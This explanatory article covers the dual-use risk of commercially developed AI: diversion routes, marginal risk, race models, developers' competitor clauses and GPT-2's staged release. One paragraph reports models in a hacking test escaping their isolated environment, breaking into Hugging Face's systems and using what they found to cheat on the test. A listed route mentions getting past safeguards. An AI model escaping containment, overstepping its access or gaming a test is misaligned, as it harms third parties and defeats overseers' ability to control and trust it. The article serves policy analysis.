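# Dual-use risk of commercially developed AI: how capabilities built for the market can be diverted to harm

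## What dual use and diversion mean for AI

A dual-use technology is one that people can use for both legitimate and harmful ends. The industrial synthesis of ammonia is an old example, since it gave farmers cheap fertiliser and armies a steady supply of explosives. Commercially developed artificial intelligence (AI) is also dual-use. Companies sell general-purpose models, which learn from very large bodies of text and computer code. These models write software, answer questions about chemistry and biology, and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Customers pay for these abilities to get ordinary work done, but spies, criminals and weapon-makers also have uses for them.

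Defenders and attackers both need to find flaws in software. Suppose a program that receives files over the internet never checks the length of a file's name, so that a very long name spills into the part of memory that determines what the computer does next. Whoever discovers this knows where the mistake is and what input triggers it. The program's maker needs that knowledge to write a correction, called a patch, and an intruder needs it to write an exploit, an input that uses the mistake to take control of the machine. Both do the same work until they find the mistake, and so does an AI model that reads the code for either of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, calls the use of language models in cybersecurity "inherently dual use" in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

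Once a flaw is found, the defender has more work to do than the intruder. The software's maker must write a patch that breaks nothing else, distribute it, and wait for users to install it, while the intruder needs only one machine that still runs the old version. Specialists call a flaw that the maker does not know of, or has not fixed, a zero-day vulnerability. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency DARPA, automated systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software but produced only 11 patches, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, judges that attackers have the advantage now and may keep it for some time.

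A developer cannot easily sell the helpful part of a model's coding ability without the harmful part. As Rescorla points out, many of a general-purpose model's skills come from its general training rather than deliberate teaching, and a model that writes sound code must be able to recognise unsound code.

### Three meanings of "dual-use"

In export law, the two uses are civilian and military. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), defines a dual-use item in *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* as one with civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, warfare or weapons of mass destruction. The European Union's definition, in EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, covers items, including software and technology, with both civil and military purposes. Officials list such items, and a company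 that wants to export one must tell them what it is selling, to whom, in which country and for what end use.

That procedure suits a centrifuge better than a general-purpose model, which has no single end use to declare. The European Union's rules and the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among some forty countries, cover software but exempt any that is "generally available to the public". The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 policy brief, pointed to this exemption and found that none of the widely accepted international frameworks explicitly listed advanced AI models as dual-use.

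Life scientists apply the term "dual use" to research, and the harm need not be military. In 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) issued guidance on research that has a clear benefit but that someone could misuse to harm humans, other animals, agriculture or the environment, according to BioSpectrum India's *Global guidance framework for responsible use of life sciences* (2022). WHO warned in *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) that many researchers may not recognise that their own work could be misused in this way.

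The US government has since dropped the phrase from its main policy in this area. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a notice from the federal office for health preparedness, confirms that the new policy replaces one from 2024 on "dual use research of concern". The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, instead bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. The ban does not cover purely computational research, even the design of novel biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. Otherwise, the restrictions begin when somebody proposes to make the agent. The policy's only provision for AI itself is that a White House office will convene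 a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 gave a legal definition of "dual-use foundation models". To count as one, a model had to have learned from broad data, contain tens of billions of parameters or more (the numbers a model learns in training, also called its weights) and be useful for many different purposes. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws; and evading human control through deception.

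President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Five days earlier, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had released the second draft of its voluntary guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), which repeat the order's definition. A model meets this definition even if its developer has added safeguards. NIST kept the draft open for comment until mid-March, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. A later update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) describes the draft as an active initiative as of August 2025.

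A product can easily fall outside the narrower definitions and still help someone do harm. For example, a protein-design model with one billion parameters that anyone can download is far too small for the 2023 definition, though NIST concedes that many smaller, specialised models can also be used for harm. American research policy does not prohibit the computation, and the export exemption for publicly available software may well apply. The broad sense of dual use, usable for both legitimate and harmful ends, is therefore the most useful for AI. It also covers AI that could help a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, which involves neither military activity nor biological research.

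### Diversion and its routes

Diversion is the passing of a product or capability from its intended users to someone who will misuse it. Export officials have long worried about diversion of physical goods, and they have legal tests for it. With AI there are at least six routes:

- An adversary opens an account under a false name, or through a front company, and rents the model like any other customer.
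- An account holder gets past the safeguards that should make the model refuse a harmful request.
- A competitor collects a model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them, a technique known as distillation.
- An intruder or a disloyal employee copies the weights from the developer's computers.
- Anyone at all downloads a model whose weights the developer has published.
- A buyer acquires advanced chips that export rules deny it, and uses them to train or run a model of its own.

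NIST distinguishes unauthorised access from unauthorised use. A thief who copies a model's weights has gained unauthorised access. A customer who tricks a model into helping with an attack has misused legitimate access, which better server security would not prevent. Distillation is harder to classify because the competitor may hold a valid account, but NIST's definition of unauthorised access includes obtaining, without permission, information that substantially helps someone recreate a model's capabilities. Downloading published weights involves neither unauthorised access nor unauthorised use.

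All of these routes require a product that works. An AI system can also do harm by pursuing an aim that neither its developer nor its user intended, a failure that researchers call misalignment. CSIS distinguishes a model that obediently helps a malicious user from one that breaks rules while trying to be useful. The two problems can overlap. On 21 July 2026 the AI developer OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal test of hacking ability had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The hacking ability was dual-use, but no outsider had diverted it. Checks on customers would not have prevented the break-in, whereas better training and containment might have. Strictly, dual-use risk concerns malicious users of obedient models, but the 2023 definition also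 included misalignment by listing evasion of human control alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

### Hosted models and open weights

How much a developer can do about diversion depends first on how it supplies the model. A hosted model runs on the developer's or a cloud provider's servers, and customers use it over the internet. The provider can train the model to refuse certain requests, run separate filters on inputs and outputs, monitor use for suspicious patterns, and close accounts. Rescorla rates such guardrails "modestly effective", in a continuing contest between their builders and people who defeat them.

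An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Users can leave out the developer's filters and retrain the model until it stops refusing requests, with little loss of ability. Modified copies already circulate widely, according to Rescorla. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies, so if someone finds a new way to undo the refusals next year, it will work on copies that looked safe at release. Rescorla puts the cost of training a model in the tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, while adjusting a finished one is relatively cheap, so publishing the weights gives away most of the expensive part.

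An adversary who uses an open-weight model must still supply the computers and accept a model somewhat behind the best, since the most capable models are all hosted. Rescorla estimates that the leading Chinese models, which include the strongest open-weight ones, have historically trailed by about six months to a year. Open-weight models also have legitimate benefits. A hospital or law firm may prefer a model that runs on its own machines to one that requires sending confidential records to a supplier, and Rescorla regards open-weight models from trustworthy developers as an important protection against malicious ones.

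### Sophisticated and opportunistic adversaries

A sophisticated adversary, such as a state intelligence service, can find a substitute when it loses access to a capability. It can rent a model from a rival company, steal model weights, run an open-weight model or pay skilled people to do the work by hand. An opportunistic adversary depends on easy access. A fraudster with a laptop and a stolen credit card may well give up, or turn to something simpler, once the provider closes the account.

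Sophisticated and opportunistic attackers differ more in their options than in their talent. Money can substitute for expertise, and Rescorla expects well-funded attackers to use open-weight models even if they employ no AI specialists. The same group can be sophisticated in one field and opportunistic in another. For example, criminals with ten years' experience of breaking into banks may know nothing about growing a virus.

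Rescorla concludes that preventing sophisticated users from misusing models is impractical, and that policy should focus on limiting the damage downstream. Developers' own rules mostly address less skilled users. Many developers publish frameworks that commit them to further tests or safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability. The Frontier Model Forum compared its members' frameworks as of January 2026 and found that the levels for cyber risk mostly concern help to people with little skill. The frameworks generally do not address highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although the forum acknowledges that these groups may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's was a partial exception, since its highest level includes help to an expert, well-funded attacker against hardened targets. The forum suggests that advanced groups may gain less immediate value from the tools, which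 is a claim about marginal risk.

### Marginal risk and distance to harm

Marginal risk is the harm that a model's release adds beyond what adversaries could already do. NIST applies its guidelines only to this added harm, and tells developers to consider the tools already available to an adversary before judging a new model. For example, suppose a novice and a state agency each spend a year trying to find and exploit a new flaw in a widely used mail server. Only the agency has experts and its own software for the job.

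| | Novice | State agency |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without the model | 1% | 90% |
| Chance of success with the model | 20% | 92% |
| Added by the model | 19 percentage points | 2 percentage points |

The same model greatly improves the novice's chances but barely changes the agency's. If a rival open-weight model would already have raised the novice's chances to 15%, the new model adds only 5 points for the novice too.

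The model's help to the agency can still matter, because NIST defines risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its size. If a novice's break-in would cost its victims $1 million and the agency's $50 million, the model adds $190,000 of expected damage in the novice's case (0.19 × $1 million) and $1 million in the agency's (0.02 × $50 million). Ten such novices would together add $1.9 million, more than the agency. An assessor therefore needs to know how many people would try and how much damage each could do, as well as how much the model helps them. A yearly success rate also doesn't show how quickly an attacker succeeds. An agency that finds the flaw it needs in three days instead of three months can attack many more targets.

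The comparison has its own weakness, because the baseline rises with each better model. In the example, the open-weight rival added 14 percentage points and the newer model then added 5. If the same rise were split among a dozen releases, every developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk while the novice's chance climbed from 1% to 20%. So although marginal risk is a sound measure of what one release changes, it is a poor measure of how much danger has built up.

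CSIS explains where the added risk comes from using an actor's "distance to harm", which it pictures as a gate and a ladder. The gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height represents how difficult the outcome is to achieve, not how severe it would be. The actor reaches the gate by climbing a ladder whose rungs are expertise, money, materials, equipment, staff and access. Every actor already has some rungs, and a state programme may have most of them. AI can supply some of the missing ones, for instance by writing code or diagnosing a failed experiment, and the risk depends on what is still missing afterwards.

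AI may supply nearly everything a hacker needs, because almost the whole operation takes place on computers. Biology has more steps that a model cannot perform. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with others who had only the internet. A trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory found that access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage task. The results are compatible, since writing a protocol is one step and carrying it out in the laboratory takes several more, though the trial is weak evidence about what stronger models would do. Nuclear weapons are even further out of reach for a private individual, who has no enriched uranium and nowhere to process it, but a state with reactors and trained engineers might use AI to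 save time on design and procurement.

CSIS therefore recommends placing each safeguard at the barrier that AI is weakening. For hacking, that could mean restricting access to the most capable models and giving defenders secure access to them. For biology, it includes checking the customers and the sequences when laboratories order synthetic DNA, because a digital design becomes a physical danger only when somebody makes it.

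## How competition brings dangerous capabilities forward

Competition may lead AI developers to equip criminals unintentionally. The economic argument for this rests on three claims, each open to objection. Customers pay for general skill, and dangerous skill comes with it. The developer keeps the revenue from a release, while other people bear most of the harm. Once a rival offers a similar model, withholding one's own does little to prevent misuse.

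### The argument and the objections

AI insiders generally expect businesses to become the largest source of revenue, according to *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Businesses currently use AI mostly to make software engineers more productive and to automate office functions. A new model has little time to earn back its cost, because within a few months there will probably be a better hosted model and a free open-weight model about as good as the original. A company that spends three of those months on safeguards gives up much of the period in which it can charge the most. But many customers may not need the best model. CNAS leaves open how much of the market will go to cheap models that are "good enough". The larger that share, the less a company gains by rushing out a stronger model.

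There is some evidence that dangerous capabilities come with general ones. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model, Astra, could find unknown flaws and develop exploits for many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. One of the 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) called dangerous capabilities "an emergent property of scaling AI systems" and therefore hard to predict. But a company can also choose to train a model for security work, whatever skill general training would have produced, and some customers will pay for that. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists GPT-6 Cyber, a cybersecurity product that the company launched on 5 November 2026.

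Most of the harm falls on people outside the company. For example, criminals might use a model to shut down the computers of a hospital that has no contract with the model's developer. The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed rated AI users and the affected public as the most vulnerable to AI risks, and assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They also judged developers moderately to highly vulnerable, since developers can face lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations.

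Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that an adversary who already has an adequate substitute loses little when one company restricts its model. Whether a rival's model is adequate depends on the task. One that can find software flaws may be unable to carry out a whole intrusion. There may also be a delay before any substitute appears. Commey cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A leading developer that holds back can therefore still delay some adversaries, and opportunistic ones may not look for a substitute at all.

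### A worked example

Commey writes a company's payoff from a release policy as

U = π − χJ

Here π is the company's profit and J is the total harm that follows, measured in money, with later harm counting for less. The company takes into account a share χ (chi) of that harm. At χ = 0 it ignores the harm, and at χ = 1 it gives the harm the same weight as its own profit. Lawsuits, customers and managers' consciences can raise χ.

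Suppose, using invented numbers, that restricting a model costs a company 40 in profit. If the company is alone in the market, restriction cuts the harm by 120, from 200 to 80. The company gains from restriction if 120χ is greater than 40, so χ must exceed 1/3. Society as a whole gains regardless of χ, because it avoids 120 of harm for 40 of lost profit.

If a rival has a similar model and faces the same choice, but only one of the two companies releases its model, most adversaries use that one, and the harm falls only to 180.

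| | Harm | Profit given up | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies release | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| One releases, one restricts | 180 | 40 | 220 |
| Both restrict | 80 | 80 | 160 |

If a company expects its rival to release, restricting its own model costs 40 and prevents only 20 of harm, so restricting is never worthwhile for the company, even at χ = 1. It isn't in society's interest either, because the total cost in the table is highest when only one company restricts its model.

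Joint restraint is the best outcome. It costs the two companies 80 in profit and prevents 120 in harm. But if one company has restricted its model, the other can gain 40 in profit by releasing its own, which raises the harm from 80 to 180. Releasing is in its interest if 100χ is less than 40, so each company has a reason to defect from joint restraint when χ is below 0.4.

Between 1/3 and 0.4, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would rather hold back together than release together, but each does better by releasing no matter what the other does. Below 1/3, they would not want an agreement to hold back. Above 0.4, neither would break one, but if each expects the other to release, both still will, because neither gains by being the first to hold back.

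The result depends heavily on the figure of 180. If the rival's model were much weaker, so that restraint by the leader alone cut the harm to 120, restraint would reduce the harm by 80 and be worthwhile at any χ above 0.5. The cost of 40 is also a simplification, because a company that restricts its model alone probably loses customers to its rival, and it may lose fewer if the rival restricts its model too.

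Private incentives can lead a company to make a model too open or not open enough. Commey notes that keeping a model on the company's own servers protects its subscription revenue, its usage data and its control over what others build on the model. A company that profits this way, but gains nothing from the protection that wider access would give defenders, may restrict access more than society would want. A company may also publish weights to set a technical standard or undercut a competitor's product, and leave others to bear the harm from misuse.

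### A model of the race

The worked example starts with finished models. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models how much care developers take while they race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

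Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ represents how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. When μ is large, a team gains little by skimping.

In the simplest version, no team knows any capabilities, including its own. All of them then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

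- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ.
- A disaster becomes more likely by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Those have probability 1/n, so it loses ε/n.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain from cutting further equals the loss. This happens at a safety level of s = μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and μ is the reward for skill. The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en, so more teams or more enmity raise the risk and a greater reward for skill lowers it.

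Information raises the risk as well. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

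In the model, a team that knows it is weak drops its precautions to improve its chance of winning. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it cuts safety if the second team is close behind. Extra teams and extra information usually make the race more dangerous, but both patterns have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take the risk and a weak team seldom beats a large field. When enmity between teams is low and skill matters little, the race can be safer if all capabilities are public than if each team knows only its own. The race is never more dangerous when teams know no capabilities, including their own, than when they have either kind of information.

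Later models mostly address different questions. Commey describes one in which developers decide how open to be during the race, and another about the timing of releases. The main reasons to doubt the 2013 model are its assumptions. It has a single winner, whereas CNAS describes a market in which a lead lasts a few months and several companies sell similar products. Precautions in the model only slow a team down, although a business may well pay more for a reliable system. The disaster it considers is an accident with the winner's own AI, so the model doesn't directly cover criminals who misuse a product that works. The model does show how teams that would all prefer safety can end up with very little of it, but its percentages are not forecasts.

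### Competitor clauses in safety frameworks

Two leading developers have safety rules that depend partly on what their rivals do. One is OpenAI, whose Preparedness Framework sets out the tests and safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. In April 2025 OpenAI added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

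The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds. In the worked example, a second release raises the harm only from 180 to 200, so a company could argue that following its rival changes little. Any test of marginal risk has the same weakness. The wording may also be out of date, because Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. As an example of how much computing a safeguard can require, Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

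Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor in sales to businesses, used to make an unconditional promise. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 the company replaced that promise. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. An appendix makes three commitments that depend on competitors:

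- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if it must.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

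These commitments closely match the worked example. The first covers a company alone in the market, and the second covers a company whose rivals show restraint. Anthropic makes no firm promise for the case where a rival releases without strong safeguards, in which a company never benefits from restraint in the example. It says only that it would strongly consider a pause in cases the appendix does not cover.

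The first two commitments also apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. A model that was excellent at hacking but lacked this ability would not trigger them. The policy does keep some protections regardless of what rivals do, including filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation has not yet arisen. The clauses are therefore good evidence of how the companies think about competition, but they don't show that either company has dropped a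 safeguard because of a rival. A company that wanted looser rules for some other reason could also use competition as an excuse.

There is also evidence on the other side. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after the Hugging Face incident, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The company's own models had done the damage and its name was in the news, so it presumably took much more of the harm into account than it would have if an anonymous customer had misused a product.

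### What experts and employees report

The survey by Saeri and colleagues was a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. It ran for three rounds in late 2025 and covered 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics", a race among developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. The panel rated its severity at 3.49 out of 5 on average, which put it at the top of the list, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

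| | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, current practices | Chance with cost-effective mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |

Experts expected mitigation to help a lot with competition, which fits the view that competition is a problem of incentives. But the study did not specify the mitigations, so each expert may have imagined a different set. "Catastrophe" also covered very different events, from more than a million deaths to more than $100 billion in financial losses. The percentages are averages of opinion, and there is no record of past catastrophes to check them against. When the experts named the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common answers. Perhaps they saw it as a cause of other harms rather than a harm in itself.

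*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Researchers and other staff with direct knowledge of the models told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Some insiders thought the technical problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

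The sources were anonymous, and they worried more about people losing control of the models than about customers misusing them. Their account also weakens the simplest version of the economic argument, because the companies had not released these models. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

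A company can still profit from a model it withholds from customers. CNAS lists internal use as one of four ways to make money from AI, since a company can use a model to write its successor's code or improve its other products. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Such a model receives less outside scrutiny and can still leak, and its developer may see less need for safeguards.

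### How commerce also restrains

Some customers want safer products. CNAS expects established businesses to be cautious buyers, particularly in regulated industries where an AI failure could interrupt a vital service, damage the company's reputation and lead to lawsuits. If such buyers provide most of the revenue, developers may compete to show that their models are reliable, which CNAS calls "a race to the top". Governments should be even more cautious about military and security systems, and they can write safety requirements into their contracts.

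Pressure from customers works better against malfunctions than against diversion. A bank that buys a coding model has good reason to check that it won't damage the bank's own systems, but much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help somebody attack a hospital. CNAS expects business customers' caution to benefit national security only imperfectly, and expects ordinary consumers to demand even less. Buyers also struggle to compare products because developers' safety documents follow no common format and are written for technical readers. A government customer may even push for weaker guardrails, as CNAS notes of a contract dispute over guardrails between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

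Safeguards can also drive away legitimate customers. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company's responders asked commercial models to analyse records of the attack. The models refused, apparently because the real attack commands in the records triggered their safeguards. The responders finished the work with an open-weight model on their own computers, as Commey recounts. A developer that wants security teams as customers has a commercial reason to make its safeguards more precise, but also to loosen them.

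Commerce also funds defence, and products such as GPT-6 Cyber give developers a reason to improve the tools that defenders use. Corrigan argues in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* that competition encourages innovation and makes a country more resilient to economic disruption and technological surprise, because the country does not depend on a few similar systems. If every hospital used the same model, a method of defeating it would work at all of them. Corrigan's argument is compatible with the 2013 race model, since having several developers can make the economy more robust while giving each of them a reason to take less care.

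### Liability, common rules and agreements

Liability affects χ because developers would take more of the harm into account if victims could recover their losses from them. The law is still unsettled. US internet platforms have long been protected from liability for what their users post, but according to CNAS, recent legal scholarship suggests that this protection probably does not extend to AI-generated text. Courts are already hearing cases about chatbots whose users later killed themselves or others. CNAS would prefer that Congress settle the rules in advance. It also recommends supporting a market in AI insurance, since some large insurers have begun to exclude AI from their general policies because they cannot measure the risk.

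Liability for diversion is harder to enforce than liability for a faulty product. The victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, or whether the attack would have succeeded without it. No company can pay out more than it owns, so liability deters the largest harms least. Liability may also make developers too cautious. They would pay for attacks that their models assisted but earn little from attacks that their models helped defenders prevent, so they would have reason to refuse anything that looked like hacking.

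In the worked example, even perfect liability would not be enough. Once χ rises above 0.4, two companies that have agreed to hold back will both keep the agreement, but neither has a reason to hold back first, so they still need a way to do it at the same time.

Common rules can give companies a reason to hold back by changing the profit from a release. Suppose a company gives harm one-fifth the weight it gives profit (χ = 0.2). If it breaks an agreement, it gains 40 in profit and weighs the extra harm at 20, so any penalty above 20 keeps the agreement in place. If it expects its rival to release anyway, its own restraint prevents only 20 of harm, which it weighs at 4, and the penalty must exceed 36. Smaller penalties are therefore enough when companies expect their rivals to comply.

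Some rules of this kind already exist. OpenAI has published an explanation of how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic recommends going further and having independent bodies decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. It also wants countries to harmonise their standards, because developers could otherwise benefit from the weakest ones.

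Developers could also make agreements among themselves. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has called for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, with developers required to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. The company argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, and says that its own pause weakened its competitive position. It has not yet specified the first limit or what proof would be enough to pass it.

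Competition law is one obstacle to AI companies agreeing to delay their best products, because such an agreement can look like an agreement to limit supply, which is normally illegal. CNAS therefore asks the US government to state when AI companies may share information and coordinate on safety.

Verification is another obstacle. Anthropic's conditional commitments require strong evidence about what its competitors are doing, and Anthropic admits that it will often not have enough information to know whether the commitments apply. OpenAI has published a measure of its models' progress to help establish a common yardstick. Publishing such measures carries a risk, because in the race model teams that know how close their rivals are may cut safety further. But Armstrong and colleagues also recognised that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. It may therefore be safer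 for companies to disclose their safeguards, or let an independent body inspect their capabilities in confidence, than to publish every advance.

An agreement also has to include the developers whose models adversaries would use instead. If two companies hold back while a third publishes a comparable open-weight model, most of the harm still occurs and the two have given up profits for little benefit. The case for joint restraint therefore weakens as more companies become able to build a dangerous capability.

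## GPT-2 and the first staged release of a language model

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a little-known research laboratory, withheld GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared misuse. Other developers had not agreed to do the same. GPT-2 had learned to predict the next word from the text of eight million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could continue for several paragraphs in the same style. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, did worse on technical ones, and sometimes described impossible events such as fires burning under water.

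### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages, and abusive or fake social media posts. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped that few would do so at first, giving everyone else time to discuss the consequences.

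Later, in May, OpenAI moved to what it called a staged release, MIT Technology Review reported. It would publish larger and larger versions of the model and study the effects in between. Synced (2019) reported the final stage on 5 November.

| Stage (2019) | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
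| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University, one of four institutions that studied the larger models before their public release.

### What the partners found

In an earlier Cornell experiment, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on selected material) and showed that it could then produce propaganda for white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist causes. A team at the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise the model's text after fine-tuning, and a team at the University of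 Oregon developed tests for bias.

OpenAI also built its own detector, which recognised about 95% of the full model's text. But in August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Suppose a model wrote 100 of the 10,000 posts on a website, and a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds of post. It would catch 95 of the model's posts but also flag 495 that people wrote, so most of its flags would be wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag only about ten posts that people wrote.

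By November, OpenAI had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. This is only mildly reassuring, because good synthetic text is hard to notice and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

The Cornell scores also made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model, which was only 0.19 points more convincing than the 774-million-parameter version. But OpenAI had itself released that version three months earlier, and the full model was 0.84 points more convincing than the one released in May. Counting only the risk added by the latest release understated the total increase, as it also does when rival developers release models one after another.

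### How soon outsiders caught up

The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard (2019) estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that another organisation would need at least a couple of months and $50,000 to $100,000 to reproduce the model. He estimated that someone willing to wait ten months could do it for about $20,000 on eight graphics chips.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, tried to replicate GPT-2 within four months. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he described spending about 200 hours and €600 to €800, with Google donating most of the computing power. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to, but later decided against it. His copy was also poor. In *Addendum* he compared the two models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On one test his model scored 109 and GPT-2 scored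 8.6. Leahy had matched OpenAI's model size and hardware, but not all the details of its training. He believed the faults were easy to fix.

Two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, did better. In August, after OpenAI's third stage, they and their colleagues published a full-size model that performed about as well as the original on most of their tests (*OpenGPT-2*). Neither student had worked on language models before. They adapted the code of Grover, a fake-news generator that researchers at the University of Washington had built to study defences, and used about $50,000 worth of computing, which Google again provided. The public had a comparable model about six months after the announcement and more than two months before OpenAI finished its release. The students also had to build a substitute for the dataset that OpenAI had withheld, and in 2023 people were still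 downloading this substitute close to 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

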